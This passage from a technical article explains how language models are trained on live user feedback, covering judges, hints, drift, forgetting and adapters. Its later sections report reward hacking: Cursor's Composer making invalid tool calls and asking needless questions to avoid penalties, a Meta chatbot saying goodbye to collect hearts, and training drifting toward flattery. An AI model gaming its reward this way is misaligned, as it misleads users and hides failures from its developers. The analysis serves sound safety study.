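A judge, which can be a copy of the same model, then reads the reply and what followed it, and votes +1, 0 or −1. It is instructed to vote +1 if the user says thanks or moves on, or if a tool runs without errors, and 0 if what followed is ambiguous. It votes −1 if the user asks to redo or change the work, even though the user may have just thought of something new.

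The vote supplies the reward half of the update. OpenClaw-RL uses GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which normally samples several replies to each prompt and sets each reply's advantage by comparing its reward with the others'. A live user sees only one reply, so the server uses the vote as the advantage. A success therefore gets an advantage of +1 even if the model nearly always succeeds with that user.

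If the follow-up contains a usable correction, the judge also writes a hint of one to three sentences, such as "Don't use that library." The server adds the hint to the original prompt and has the model recalculate the probabilities for the reply it already wrote. The aim is for the model to behave without the hint as it would have with it. This method, called on-policy distillation, is the imitation half of the update, and the model with the hint is the teacher.

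For example, suppose the four most likely tokens at one position have probabilities of 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, and the first names the unwanted library. With the hint, its probability drops to 0.03, while that of the second token, which names a better library, rises to 0.8. Their log-probabilities change by −3.0 and +1.4. The server clips both changes to the range −1 to +1, then multiplies them by the original probabilities, which gives advantages of −0.6 and +0.2. Unlike SFT, this kind of imitation can directly lower the probability of a mistake.

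The loss for token i is

Lᵢ = w_RL Lᵢ(GRPO) + w_OPD Lᵢ(distillation)

with both weights set to 1. A vote of 0 removes the first term, and a follow-up with no hint removes the second. For the personal agent, the server runs a training step after every 16 samples and then loads the new weights.

Clipping the differences matters because a hint can change some probabilities enormously. In a separate experiment on maths problems with tools, replies kept getting longer during training when the differences weren't clipped. By the end, half of the replies hit the length limit, compared with a fifth when clipping was used.

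In the main test of personalisation, a larger language model simulated three users with tasks based on school maths problems. A student wanted homework answers that didn't look AI-written, a teaching assistant wanted detailed grading, and a teacher wanted friendly comments. The developers counted how many sessions it took for the model's first reply to meet the user's preference three times in a row. They also tested Mem0 and Cognee, two systems that store what they learn outside the model's weights.

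| Method | Average sessions, one model shared by all three users | Average sessions, separate training for each user |
|---|---|---|
| Votes and hints | 10.3 | 15.0 |
| Votes only | 14.1 | 21.1 |
| Hints only | 29.7 | 29.4 |
| Mem0 | 14.5 | 15.1 |
| Cognee | 14.9 | 15.1 |

Combining the signals was clearly faster than using either alone. But when each user had a separate model, training was no faster than storing text, which is far easier to inspect and delete. The shared model's advantage may come partly from training on three users' sessions at once.

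Adding imitation didn't always help. In a test with a larger model, training with randomly chosen hints took 16.1 sessions, slightly more than the 15.8 with votes alone. OpenClaw-RL normally picks the hint that changes the model's set of most likely tokens the least, which reduced the number to about 12.5. With the smaller model, training on only the two most likely tokens at each position instead of four raised the average from 10.3 sessions to 20.2, which is worse than using no hints.

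The preferences were also unusually easy to satisfy. The test classed a reply as AI-like if it had features such as bold text or numbered lists, and classed grading as too brief if it was under 100 tokens. Phrases such as "well done!" marked a comment as friendly. In one published example, the model's comment before training was "Correct answer: 189 hours." Afterwards it wrote several paragraphs of praise, with emoji and the words "Brilliant work!" The session counts measure how fast the model picked up a style, but not whether its maths stayed correct or how well the method works with real people, whose wishes are vaguer and change.

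These results almost certainly come from training all the weights. The project's changelog, copied in scitix's *OpenClaw-RL* (2026), dates the first technical report to 10 March 2026 and LoRA support to two days later. The session counts above come from a later revision of the report, but its listed settings don't include an adapter rank, which anyone training with LoRA has to choose. The adapter version trains about 0.8% of the model's parameters. Gen-Verse warns that LoRA "may not be as effective as full fine-tuning" and describes its own tests as unfinished, so an adapter might need more sessions to learn the same preferences.

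### Learning from the follow-up without a judge

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, leave out both the judge's vote and the hint. They put the user's next message, o, straight into the prompt and compare the model's probabilities with and without it. The advantage of token i is

Aᵢ = log π(yᵢ | x, o, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁) − log π(yᵢ | x, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁)

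If a user asks for an email and then writes, "Rewrite in a formal, professional tone," words in the email such as "Hey" and "Quick" get large negative advantages. If the user instead asks an unrelated question, such as "What is 27*4?", the advantages are close to zero and the message has little effect, so nobody has to decide beforehand which messages count as feedback.

They tested this on about 14,000 real conversations from WildFeedback, the part of WildChat that Shi and colleagues had selected for its feedback. Qwen3-8B rose from 49.3% to 51.9% on AlpacaEval 2 and improved on all four other main tests. With the same number of randomly chosen WildChat conversations, it gained only 1.4 points on AlpacaEval 2, and its score on hard maths and coding prompts fell from 14.0 to 13.4. A smaller model, Qwen3-4B, gained more on AlpacaEval 2 (from 37.9% to 46.1%) but dropped from 9.0 to 7.8 on the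 hard prompts, even when trained on the selected conversations.

The same team also tried plain SFT on the logged replies, and Qwen3-4B's score on AlpacaEval 2 fell from 37.9% to 18.9%. This is a harsh test of imitation, because many of the replies came from older models such as GPT-3.5, and the team kept replies that users had complained about. Imitating only accepted replies should do less damage. But the new method improved the model using the same replies, because it could lower the probability of the parts users objected to.

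Kleine Buening and colleagues tested personalisation with simulated users. One preferred concise, casual answers that a beginner could follow. A judge preferred the trained model's replies to the original's more than 85% of the time after 50 interactions, and more than 95% after 200. When another user's preferences switched to their opposite after 250 interactions, the model soon reversed what it had learned. The researchers list no adapter rank either, so these results are probably also for full fine-tuning.

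A method without a reward model can still optimise for user approval. Under idealised assumptions about users and how the language model responds to their messages, Kleine Buening and colleagues show that the average advantage of a whole reply equals the user's hidden reward for it minus a normalising term. So if users privately enjoy flattery, training will favour it. They also warn that the method cannot by itself distinguish harmless from hostile feedback.

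### How a small preference compounds

Suppose users often ask a chatbot to assess their business plans, and at first it gives a flattering answer half the time and a candid one the other half. Users approve of 70% of the flattering answers and 60% of the candid ones. Every night, the developer trains the adapter until the chatbot gives the two answers in the same proportions as in that day's approved replies.

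Out of 100 replies on the first day, users approve of 35 flattering ones and 30 candid ones. The next day, 35/65 of the policy's replies, or 54%, are flattering. Each night multiplies the odds of flattery by 7/6, so after n nights they are (7/6)ⁿ to 1. After 20 nights, they are about 22 to 1, and 96% of replies are flattering.

Over the same period, the approval rate rises from 65% to just under 70%. A developer who watched only that number would see a slow improvement and miss that the candid answer had almost disappeared. The speed of the shift depends only on the ratio of the two approval rates. If users approved of 7% and 6% of replies, the policy would reach 96% just as fast, given enough chats.

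If the developer instead maximises approval minus a KL penalty with β = 0.1, using the original base model as the reference, the best policy multiplies the base model's odds of giving the flattering answer by e^((0.7 − 0.6)/0.1) = e ≈ 2.7. The flattering answer's share then settles at 73%. Moving from 50% to 73% raises approval by 2.3 percentage points and adds 1.1 points of penalty. Reaching 96% would raise approval by 4.6 points in total but add 5.3 points of penalty, so training stops well short of that. Repeating the training the next night changes nothing, because the reference and the approval rates are the same.

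If the developer instead resets the reference to the latest adapter each night, the odds of the flattering answer grow by a factor of e each time, and its probability passes 95% after three nights.

| Nights of training | Imitating approved replies | Reward with fixed reference | Reward with reference reset nightly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 54% | 73% | 73% |
| 3 | 61% | 73% | 95% |
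| 10 | 82% | 73% | over 99.9% |
| 20 | 96% | 73% | over 99.9% |

Resetting the reference each night limits how far the policy moves in one night, but not how far it moves in total. Twenty nights of resets at β = 0.1 lead to the same policy as one run against the original base at β = 0.005. Nightly imitation acts like a nightly reset with a β of about 0.65.

There is still good reason to reset the reference, because the penalty restrains good lessons as much as bad ones. If the two answers were a correct one and an outdated one, with the same approval rates, a fixed reference would leave the model giving the outdated answer 27% of the time forever. Approval rates alone can't be used to tell good lessons from bad ones.

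A KL penalty against a fixed reference also helps only if its weight is large enough. With β = 0.01 in this example, the flattering answer would reach 99.995% even against the original base. Jin and colleagues used a weight of 0.01 in their second experiment, and OpenClaw-RL used the same weight in its experiments with tools. Their rewards are on different scales, and real training usually stops before it reaches the best policy, so their models would not necessarily move that far.

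Real updates are also messier than this example because a few training steps on a small adapter won't match the approved replies exactly, a day's chats are a noisy sample, and users may tire of flattery.

### What freezing the base protects

Training the adapter leaves the base model's weights unchanged, so the developer can always restore the original behaviour by switching the adapter off.

That guarantee can disappear when a developer merges the adapter into the base, which scitix's instructions explain how to do after training. If the next adapter starts from the merged model, switching that adapter off gives the merged model rather than the original base. The trainer is then using a reset reference, perhaps without anyone having chosen it. Merging also loosens the limit set by the adapter's rank, since 20 successive corrections of rank 8 can add up to one of rank 160. Saving an untouched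 copy of the base avoids the first problem, provided the trainer still uses that copy as the reference.

Freezing the base weights does much less to protect the model's behaviour while the adapter is on. The adapter's rank limits the number of directions in which it can shift each matrix's output, but not how far. In the flattery example, the base weights could stay frozen for all 20 nights while the share of candid answers fell from 50% to 4%.

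Deleting the adapter doesn't remove the flattering replies from the logs either. About 80% of the replies approved over those 20 days would be flattering, because the later adapters produced so many of them. If the developer trained a new adapter on the original base model to match all the saved replies, it would flatter users about 80% of the time after one night.

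## Drift and decay over many updates

In the flattery example, the model drifted even though the judge recorded every user's reaction correctly. Real judges make mistakes, which can carry over from one update to the next.

A judge can make many mistakes without harming the model. On the hard task from earlier, only a quarter of the accepted examples were successes, but that is higher than the model's success rate of 10%. If training makes the model match the accepted examples exactly, its success rate rises to 25% the next day, then to 50%, 75% and 90% over the following days.

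That improvement depends on having enough examples. If the judge accepts only two a night, there is a 56% chance that both are failures, and training on them is likely to make the model worse, so that it produces fewer successes the next day. The calculation also assumes that the judge stays equally accurate, which is doubtful when the model judges its own work.

### Nightly updates for up to a year

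Kongsilp ran a loop of this kind for up to a year and found no earlier results over weeks of nightly updates to compare it with. The base model was Qwen3, with 0.6 billion weights in most experiments and 1.7 billion in some. Training changed only a rank-8 adapter on the top eight layers of the frozen base model. Each day the model attempted 30 tasks, a simulated user reacted, and a judge chose which attempts to accept. Each night the trainer ran SFT on the accepted attempts and DPO on pairs of failed and corrected ones, mixing in the 150 most recent examples. The model used the new adapter the next day, regardless of the adapter's performance.

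In most experiments the model shopped on WebShop, a simulated online store with 1,000 products. It read a request, searched, and had 15 steps to buy something. Scores run from 0 to 100 and measure how well its purchases matched the requests in 50 tasks it never trained on.

Kongsilp compared five kinds of judge over 127 runs:

- the true outcome, which accepted any purchase that earned at least half of the shop's maximum score
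- the user's verdict, taken directly from the simulation so that nothing could misread it
- the model itself, reviewing its own steps and purchase
- the model itself, with the user's words added
- a separate reader, a frozen 0.6-billion-weight model with its own adapter, which saw the request and the user's reaction but never the attempt

When training used the true outcome as the judge, the average score rose from 13 to about 62 within a week and stayed there. One such run lasted a year and scored 61 on the final day.

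Self-judging worked almost as well at first. On day 7, the runs in which the model judged alone averaged 55, and those in which it also saw the user's words averaged 45. By day 14, scores had fallen in all nine runs, and the averages were 27 and 23. Kongsilp then did five year-long runs of the second type, in case the decline was temporary. They peaked at 52 around day 6, fell back to their starting level of 15 by day 14, and ended the year at an average of 5, with three of them at 0.

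Changing the adapter design didn't stop the decline. Besides the standard design, Kongsilp tried three others: halving the learning rate every four days, freezing the adapter every two days and adding a new one, and adding new adapters of ever smaller rank. All four designs averaged between 46 and 53 on day 7, and between 26 and 38 on day 14. If the decline had come only from new training overwriting the old, the frozen adapters should have done better.

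### Polite users and scarce examples

Kongsilp built three versions of the separate reader. The first dealt with simulated users who reacted plainly to the outcome. Its runs accepted at most seven examples in two weeks, yet four of the five ended between 34 and 59.

The second had more realistic users, some of whom gave up politely. Two of its runs reached 55 and 57. In each of the other three, the reader accepted between one and three polite give-ups on the first night. After that night, those runs fell to between 0 and 3 and never recovered.

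The third reader first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict. Four of its five runs scored between 53 and 60 on day 14, close to the 63 achieved with the true outcome. The fifth had collapsed to 0 after training on a single give-up on the first night. The other four fell to between 36 and 44 on day 30 and between 9 and 22 on day 60, although no more than 10% of their accepted examples were failures.

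| Judge | Simulated users | Average WebShop score on day 14 |
|---|---|---|
| True outcome | Plain | 63.2 |
| User's verdict, never misread | Plain | 41.6 |
| The model itself | Plain | 27.0 |
| The model itself, with the user's words | Plain | 23.1 |
| No judge and no training | Plain | 14.2 |
| First reader | Plain | 39.7 |
| Second reader | Realistic | 22.5 |
| Third reader | Realistic | 45.1 |

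The averages for the second and third readers hide a split, because almost every run ended either near the best score or near zero.

The cause of the later fade is unknown. A shortage of examples is an obvious possibility, since the third reader accepted about two a day, compared with 20 or 21 for the true outcome. Kongsilp doubts this because the first reader's runs had even fewer examples and kept their gains. But those runs ended on day 14, when the third reader's runs were also still doing well.

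Repetition could be part of the problem. The store of recent examples held about 40 to 50 accepted attempts. With only two accepted a day, each stayed in training for around three weeks, compared with about two days when the true outcome decided which attempts were accepted. The adapter may therefore have overfitted to a few dozen shopping trips. Kongsilp suggests limiting the true-outcome judge to two examples a day, which would show whether having so few examples is enough to cause the fade even when they are clean.

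### When users can't see the result

The last experiment used τ²-bench, the customer-service test in which customers can't see the database that the model changes. Gemini 3 Flash simulated the customers. The model trained on airline and retail tasks for 30 days, and its tests also covered telecom, which it never trained on. Each row of the table averages three runs.

| Model and judge | Airline tasks completed | Retail tasks completed | Telecom tasks completed | Accepted examples that had succeeded |
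|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B, true outcome | 28% → 35% | 11% → 6% | 32% → 10% | 100% |
| 1.7B, third reader | 25% → 2% | 11% → 3% | 33% → 8% | 20% |
| 0.6B, true outcome | 32% → 32% | 5% → 5% | 32% → 12% | 100% |
| 0.6B, third reader | 35% → 35% | 5% → 5% | 31% → 17% | 20% |

When the reader judged the conversations, 80% of those it accepted were failures in which the customer had thanked the agent. The larger model collapsed, while the smaller one held steady on the tasks it practised. Kongsilp attributes the smaller model's stability to how little it learned, at about two conversations a day.

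Problems also appeared when the training examples were all correct. When conversations were selected by their true outcome, all of them were successes, but about three-quarters came from airline tasks, where the models succeeded more often. The larger model improved on airline tasks and got worse at telecom. Its drop in retail is within the noise, because one retail task is worth 2.5 points. Kongsilp suggests that learning from success may narrow a model towards what it already does well. The τ²-bench experiments had no run without training for comparison, so another feature of the setup could have caused part of the decline.

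### How much do the failed examples explain?

Kongsilp pooled 97 WebShop runs and compared each run's share of failures among its accepted examples with its score on day 14. The rank correlation was −0.81, where −1 would mean that runs with a larger share of failures always scored lower. It weakens to −0.61 without the runs that used the true outcome to judge examples, which all had no accepted failures and high scores.

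Kongsilp calls this correlation partly circular. A collapsed run produces almost nothing but failures, so any mistake its judge makes adds another failure to the accepted examples. The high share of failures among accepted examples is then a result of the collapse as well as a possible cause. The correlation also comes mostly from differences between judges. Among the self-judging runs, that share ranged from 17% to 47% but barely separated the good runs from the bad ones.

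The first night gives better evidence, because every run started it at about the same level, before any could have collapsed. Of the 20 runs that used a reader, seven trained on a failed attempt that night, and six of those ended between 0 and 3. Of the other 13, one never accepted any examples and finished at 6, and the rest ended at 28 or higher. A run accepted at most six examples on its first night, so a single failed attempt could make up most of that night's training.

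The 20 runs still aren't a randomised experiment. They used three different readers, with different users and training settings, any of which could have affected the outcome. Planting a failed example in randomly chosen runs would show whether it changes the outcome.

The shop also makes one bad example unusually damaging. Before training, the model bought something on only 19% of the exam tasks and usually ran out of steps. After two weeks of training on attempts judged by their true outcome, it bought something on 99% of tasks, but its purchases matched the requests no better than before. It had mainly learned to press "Buy Now". In the runs that collapsed, the model almost stopped buying, with purchases on only 4% of tasks. Training on a failed attempt that ends without a purchase teaches the model not to buy. A chat assistant's abilities don't depend on one button, so a single bad example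 might do it less harm.

Retries complicate the comparison between judges. On WebShop, the model got a second try after a rejected attempt under every judge except the true outcome, and successful retries supplied the pairs for DPO. Some of the decline under self-judging could therefore come from the retries or from DPO. Retries can't explain the results on τ²-bench, which had none, or the first-night comparison, where every run had them.

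The models were also far smaller than most commercial chatbots, and a larger model might judge itself more accurately. All the users were simulated. Kongsilp designed the WebShop shoppers, saw how they misled the second reader, and then built the third using an example almost identical to one of their messages. The third reader's success on WebShop may therefore overstate how well it would read real people.

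### Training on a model's own replies

Filtering out failures would not prevent all decay. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* reports a test where Qwen3-32B answered a broad set of chat prompts and was then trained on its own unfiltered answers with SFT. The model got worse at IF-eval, a test of following instructions, at every practical learning rate, even though training on its own answers should change nothing on average. The proposed explanation is that each batch is a small sample that differs slightly from the model's usual behaviour. The first update moves the model towards the quirks of one batch, after which the remaining answers come from an older version of the model.

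Researchers call the extreme case model collapse. The best-known account is *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, a 2024 *Nature* paper by Shumailov and colleagues. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) confirmed that models tend towards collapse when each generation's output replaces the original data, but found that adding the output to the original data avoided it. A nightly loop that trains only on recent chats is closer to replacement, as was Kongsilp's store of old examples, which held only the model's own recent attempts.

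Those studies had no judge to filter the output. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) adds an imperfect judge to linear regression. Retraining can then improve the model in the short term, depending on the number of examples, the judge's bias and how much it rejects.

The rise and fall that Kongsilp saw under self-judging also occurs in reinforcement learning. *Co-rewarding* (2025) reports that models generating their own rewards often improve at first and then collapse. If the reward is agreement among the model's own answers, for example, the model can learn to give the same wrong answer every time. Separating the reward from the current policy made training more stable, which supports Kongsilp's choice of a frozen reader over a self-judge.

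A model can forget even when it trains on correct examples, because of the order in which they arrive. In *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026) collected successful answers from reinforcement learning runs on logic, maths and coding problems. They trained fresh copies of the starting model on those answers with SFT, either in the original order or shuffled. For each problem, they measured how far the model's final accuracy fell below its best during training. This drop was larger with the original order in all six settings. For a Llama model on coding, it averaged 12.4 points with the original order and 4.3 after shuffling.

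An average score can hide such losses. In one of the maths settings, the model's best accuracy on each problem during training was on average 15.6 points above where it started. By the end it had lost 7.9 of those points, but the average score showed only the net gain of 7.7. A live loop always trains on chats in their original order, because it can't shuffle in chats that haven't happened yet.

### Does an adapter forget less?

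Training a small adapter seems less likely to damage old abilities than retraining every weight. Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) found this for code in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*. After training on coding instructions, a fully retrained model scored 0.414 on tests of its earlier abilities, and one with a rank-64 adapter scored 0.509. After training on maths, though, a model with a rank-256 adapter forgot nearly as much as a fully retrained one.

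LoRA adapters may forget less than full fine-tuning partly because they learn less. *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) compared the two methods on BERT, a small older language model, trained on several classification tasks in turn. Accuracy on earlier tasks dropped by an average of 19.9 points with full fine-tuning and 0.6 points with LoRA. But full fine-tuning ended with higher average accuracy, at 64.5% compared with 59.5% for LoRA.

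*LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) found that LoRA forgot less than full fine-tuning even when both had fitted the new task equally well, but forgot more at high learning rates. *Optimizer-Model Consistency* (2026) questions LoRA's advantage more broadly, because Biderman and colleagues considered only the learning rate that was best for the new task. At lower rates, and with the same optimizer as in pretraining, there was always a fully fine-tuned model that both learned more and forgot less than LoRA. These experiments used GPT-2, which is small and old. For a developer who wants to limit forgetting, the learning rate therefore deserves at least as much attention as the choice of LoRA.

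LoRA did poorly in two tests of learning new facts. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025), teaching models single facts with either LoRA or full training made them much worse at general-knowledge questions and maths problems. Thinking Machines Lab taught Qwen3-8B the contents of its internal documents. The LoRA version learned less about the documents than the fully trained version and still got worse at following instructions.

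### Does on-policy training forget less?

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on maths, science questions and tool use, with either SFT on outside answers or on-policy reinforcement learning, then tested it on six unrelated benchmarks. SFT improved the new skill but weakened old ones, while reinforcement learning left the benchmark scores almost unchanged, even without a KL penalty.

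They explain this by how far training moves the model. A task usually has many good solutions, and a model that learns from its own answers tends to find one close to what it already does. SFT pulls the model towards the outside answers, whatever they look like. In their experiments, forgetting closely followed the KL divergence between the old and new models, measured on prompts from the new task. A curve based on that divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a toy task with images of digits, and 71% in the language models.

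In one comparison, they had the model generate answers and trained it only on the correct ones, with no penalty for wrong answers. It forgot roughly as little as a model trained with full reinforcement learning. A model trained with a penalty for wrong answers, but on answers from outside, forgot as much as one trained with SFT. A loop that imitates accepted replies can therefore be fairly safe for old skills if the replies are the model's own and recent, and if the accepted ones are actually correct.

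*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) tested how recent the replies used for training must be to limit forgetting. When an 8-billion-weight Llama model was trained to follow instructions by imitating a larger model, its accuracy on other tasks fell by 27.8 points, compared with 3.4 under reinforcement learning. Imitating correct answers the model had written itself before training also caused heavy forgetting. Generating new answers at the start of each pass through the data reduced the forgetting to little or none. This may be why Qwen3-32B got worse in the Thinking Machines Lab test, where all its training answers came from the original model. A nightly loop that trains only on that day's chats should cause less forgetting than one that works through months of old logs.

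Chen and colleagues also found that the KL divergence didn't always predict forgetting in their experiments. Neither they nor Shenfeld and colleagues appear to have used adapters. Software checked the answers in both studies, so the models never learned from misread user feedback.

Later tests on other kinds of model gave mixed results on how far the benefit extends. In *Simple Recipe Works*, Hu, Shim and colleagues (2026) used LoRA and on-policy reinforcement learning to train robot-control models on one task after another. Average success on earlier tasks fell by 0.3 points in one set of tasks, fell by 1.0 point in another and rose by 2.4 points in a third. Removing the adapter, the on-policy training or the large pretrained model increased forgetting considerably. The tasks all involved the same robot moving household objects, and a simulator checked every attempt.

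Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, argue that earlier tests were too easy because they used tasks that were too similar or old datasets that the models might have seen in pretraining. They trained models that handle images and text on five recent, varied tasks, including medical questions, navigation and financial charts. Models trained with standard reinforcement learning forgot earlier tasks badly, and the usual KL penalty didn't prevent it.

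They trace the problem to the prompts on which the trainer measures the penalty. If B is the range of possible rewards on an old task, H the maximum length of a reply in tokens, and D the average KL divergence per token on the old task's prompts, then

drop in average reward on the old task ≤ B√(HD/2)

The trainer normally measures the KL penalty on the new task's prompts, which may be a poor guide to D. In a live loop, if today's users mostly ask about code, a penalty on their prompts may do little to protect the model's answers about medicine. Even a tiny D allows a large drop. With rewards between 0 and 1, replies of up to 1,000 tokens and D = 0.0001, the limit on the drop is 0.22.

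Evidence is also mixed for training a model to match a copy of itself that has seen extra information, as OpenClaw-RL does with hints. In *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026), this method beat standard reinforcement learning on a coding benchmark, 48.8% to 41.2%, and had slightly higher average scores on four older tests. But in *Denser ≠ Better* (2026), the same method caused more forgetting than standard reinforcement learning when training continued on further material, and training sometimes collapsed. One reason is that the copy changes along with the model it teaches, so an odd habit in one can reinforce the same habit in the other.

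### Replay, balance and a fixed anchor

Replay mixes old examples into each new round of training. Shen and colleagues reduced forgetting in seven of eight settings by adding past successes to reinforcement learning. For an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on maths, replay cut the drop from each problem's best accuracy from 17.5 points to 4.5 and raised final accuracy from 34.4% to 41.3%. They favoured problems the model seldom solved, because easy problems would otherwise have filled the store of old examples.

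A small amount of replay can prevent most forgetting. *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained models with 7 to 8 billion weights on a series of tasks, replaying the models' own answers. In the hardest case, learning later tasks lowered scores on earlier ones by an average of 13.93 points without replay. The drop was 2.29 points with a replay budget of 1% and 0.65 points with a budget of 10%.

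Replay also preserves the judge's mistakes. Shen and colleagues replayed successes that had all passed a software check, while Kongsilp's loop replayed whatever the judge had recently accepted. The third reader's collapsed run kept training on its bad examples and stayed at 0 for all 60 days. In the robot experiments, where there was little forgetting to prevent, replay gave no clear benefit.

Kongsilp proposes balancing the examples across skills to correct the lopsided training on τ²-bench, but does not test it. Balancing would also leave fewer examples. With the true outcome as judge, the larger model had about 5.3 accepted conversations a day, roughly 3.8 about airlines and 1.5 about retail. Using equal numbers of each without repeats would leave about three a day. There would still be no telecom examples, because no customer asked about telecom during practice, so the developer would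 have to get them elsewhere.

Some indirect evidence suggests that breadth helps. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) penalizes an adapter for changes to the original model that are estimated, from sample data, to affect its old abilities. Scores on old tasks were about four points higher than with plain LoRA, and a wider range of sample data reduced forgetting further.

That penalty is a fixed anchor, which ties each update to an earlier model that doesn't change. The most common anchor is a KL penalty against the base model, but the evidence for it is weak. It made little difference in most of Chen and colleagues' experiments. Shen and colleagues found that it reduced forgetting in some settings, but that replay preserved more and let the model learn more. A KL penalty against the base model can also protect only what that model could already do.

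Luo and colleagues designed an alternative for developers who can't store old data, for instance because it is private. It discourages changes to the weights that moved most during earlier tasks, and it reduced forgetting in models of three sizes.

An anchor can work better if the trainer applies it to prompts that exercise the old skills. Thinking Machines Lab trained Qwen3-8B on a mixture of company documents and general chat data, and its IF-eval score fell from 85% to 79%. The researchers then had the trained model reply to general chat prompts and trained it to match the original Qwen3-8B on those replies. Its IF-eval score recovered to 83%, and its accuracy on questions about the company rose from 36% to 41%. The researchers suggest alternating between training on new material and restoring old behaviour this way.

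Kongsilp's loop had no such anchor because it reset the DPO reference to the latest adapter every night. A fixed anchor might have slowed the decline, but it couldn't have made the judge better at recognising failures.

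## Reward hacking against real users

If a judge overrates one kind of reply, the policy learns to produce more of that kind, and a judging error that was rare in the logs becomes common. This is reward hacking, in which the policy scores well without doing what the developer wanted the reward to measure.

In a test environment, the score often comes from a program the developer can inspect, such as a set of software tests. A live system has more steps between a reply and its score, and any of them can go wrong. The server has to record the reply and match it to what the user did next. If the reply ends the conversation, there is no complaint to record. A rule then discards the cases that seem impossible to score, and the judge scores the rest from the reactions of people who may be flattered or misled. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes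 how Cursor trains its coding model, Composer, on live use. It warns that "each seam in the stack" can become something for the model to exploit.

Test environments have a different weakness because they only imitate the real product. In the Sequoia Capital podcast *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Cursor's research lead Federico Cassano says the model can sometimes tell a fake environment from a real one, and then tries tricks that earn more reward in the fake one. Live training removes that difference, but any trick the model learns will work in the real product.

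### Broken tool calls

Cursor's model Composer works by calling tools, such as reading a file or running a terminal command. Cursor originally discarded any training example with an invalid tool call. In March 2026, Jackson and colleagues reported that Composer had learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which avoided the negative reward. Cursor updates all of Composer's weights, but the flaw was in how Cursor handled the data, so training an adapter on the same data would have created the same incentive.

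Cursor has not published its reward values, but an example with simple values shows how this can happen. Suppose a success scores +1, a failure scores −1, and a discarded case contributes 0. An attempt with a 20% chance of success then scores 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × (−1) = −0.6 on average, which is worse than having the case discarded. An attempt with a chance p of success scores 2p − 1 on average, so the model gets a higher average reward from having the case discarded whenever p is below 50%.

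The broken call becomes more likely only indirectly. A discarded case never reaches the trainer, so it produces no gradient. The failed attempts do reach the trainer, and each one makes similar attempts less likely. Because the probabilities of the model's possible outputs must sum to 1, the other outputs become more likely, including the broken call. This can happen only if the model already makes broken calls sometimes, and the increase is slow while they are rare.

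The result also depends on what the trainer subtracts from each score. If it subtracts the average for scored attempts at that kind of task, −0.6 here, a success has an advantage of 1.6 and a failure −0.4. At a 20% success rate these cancel out, so broken calls gain nothing on average. But a live user sees only one attempt, so that average is hard to estimate.

If the trainer instead subtracts a single average for all tasks, the model gains by escaping any task where its chance of success is below average. Suppose the chances are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, with an average of 50%. The model first learns to escape tasks below 50%. The tasks it still attempts then average 75%, so it learns to escape those between 50% and 75% too. The average score keeps rising as the model attempts fewer and fewer tasks.

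Cursor fixed the problem by including broken calls as negative examples. If a broken call scores −1, like any other failure, an attempt with any chance of success has a higher expected score. A score of −0.5 would only partly work, because breaking the call would still score higher on average when the chance of success was below 25%.

### Questions instead of edits

Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made. A bad edit could lower its score, but it wasn't penalized for code it didn't write, so it learned to ask clarifying questions when an edit was risky.

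Asking too often is harder to fix than the broken calls, because asking is often right. Cursor wanted Composer to ask when a request was ambiguous, but because of a quirk in the reward function, the incentive to ask never reversed. Without a fix, the editing rate would have dropped steeply. Jackson and colleagues noticed the change through monitoring and modified the reward function to stabilise the rate, though they don't explain how.

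One possible remedy is to score a question by the result of the edit that follows. With the values above, if the user's answer raises the chance of success from 20% to 70%, the question has an expected score of 0.4. If the answer doesn't help, the expected score is −0.6, the same as for editing immediately. The developer would also have to score conversations that end without an edit, or the model could still avoid negative scores by asking questions until the user gave up.

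### Do users expose the cheating?

Jackson and colleagues accept that live training carries a greater risk of reward hacking, but argue that users are more likely to catch it. In a simulation, a model that hacks its reward gets a higher score. Real users are trying to get something done and are less forgiving, so each attempted hack "essentially becomes a bug report".

They also report an A/B test, which compares results between users given different versions of a product. Live training improved Composer 1.5 on all three published measures: edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-ups fell by 3.13%, and response delays fell by 10.3%.

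These results suggest that live training helped overall, but they don't rule out reward hacking, which can improve such measures too. Suppose half of a model's edits are safe and users keep 90% of them, while the other half are risky and users keep 40%. Users keep 65% overall. If the model replaces half of the risky edits with questions, the share kept rises to 73%, even though the model makes a quarter fewer edits. A developer has to track how often the model edits as well. Even in Cursor's own example, the company caught the unnecessary questions through this monitoring rather than through complaints.

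The argument is strongest when users can see that something has gone wrong and react badly to it. Programmers often can, because their code doesn't run, but users in other settings may like the hack.

### Hearts and goodbyes

Han and colleagues saw this on Meta's chatbot when they trained it to earn more heart reactions. They made three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, keeping the reward weights for helpfulness (0.7) and safety (0.3) the same and varying the weight on the number of hearts their reward model predicted. Each version then answered at least a million prompts from real users. The team mentions no adapter, so they probably used full fine-tuning.

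| Weight on predicted hearts | Hearts from users | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

In the training data, messages with "bye" were twice as likely as average to get a heart, because people often leave one at the end of a chat. The version with the highest weight on hearts started ending conversations for no reason. When one user typed gibberish, it said goodbye over and over. Both heart-trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

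The version with the most obvious hacking also received the most hearts, so the heart count did not reveal the problem. The researchers found it by reading replies. Hearts are also so rare that the 28% increase amounted to only 28 more per 100,000 messages.

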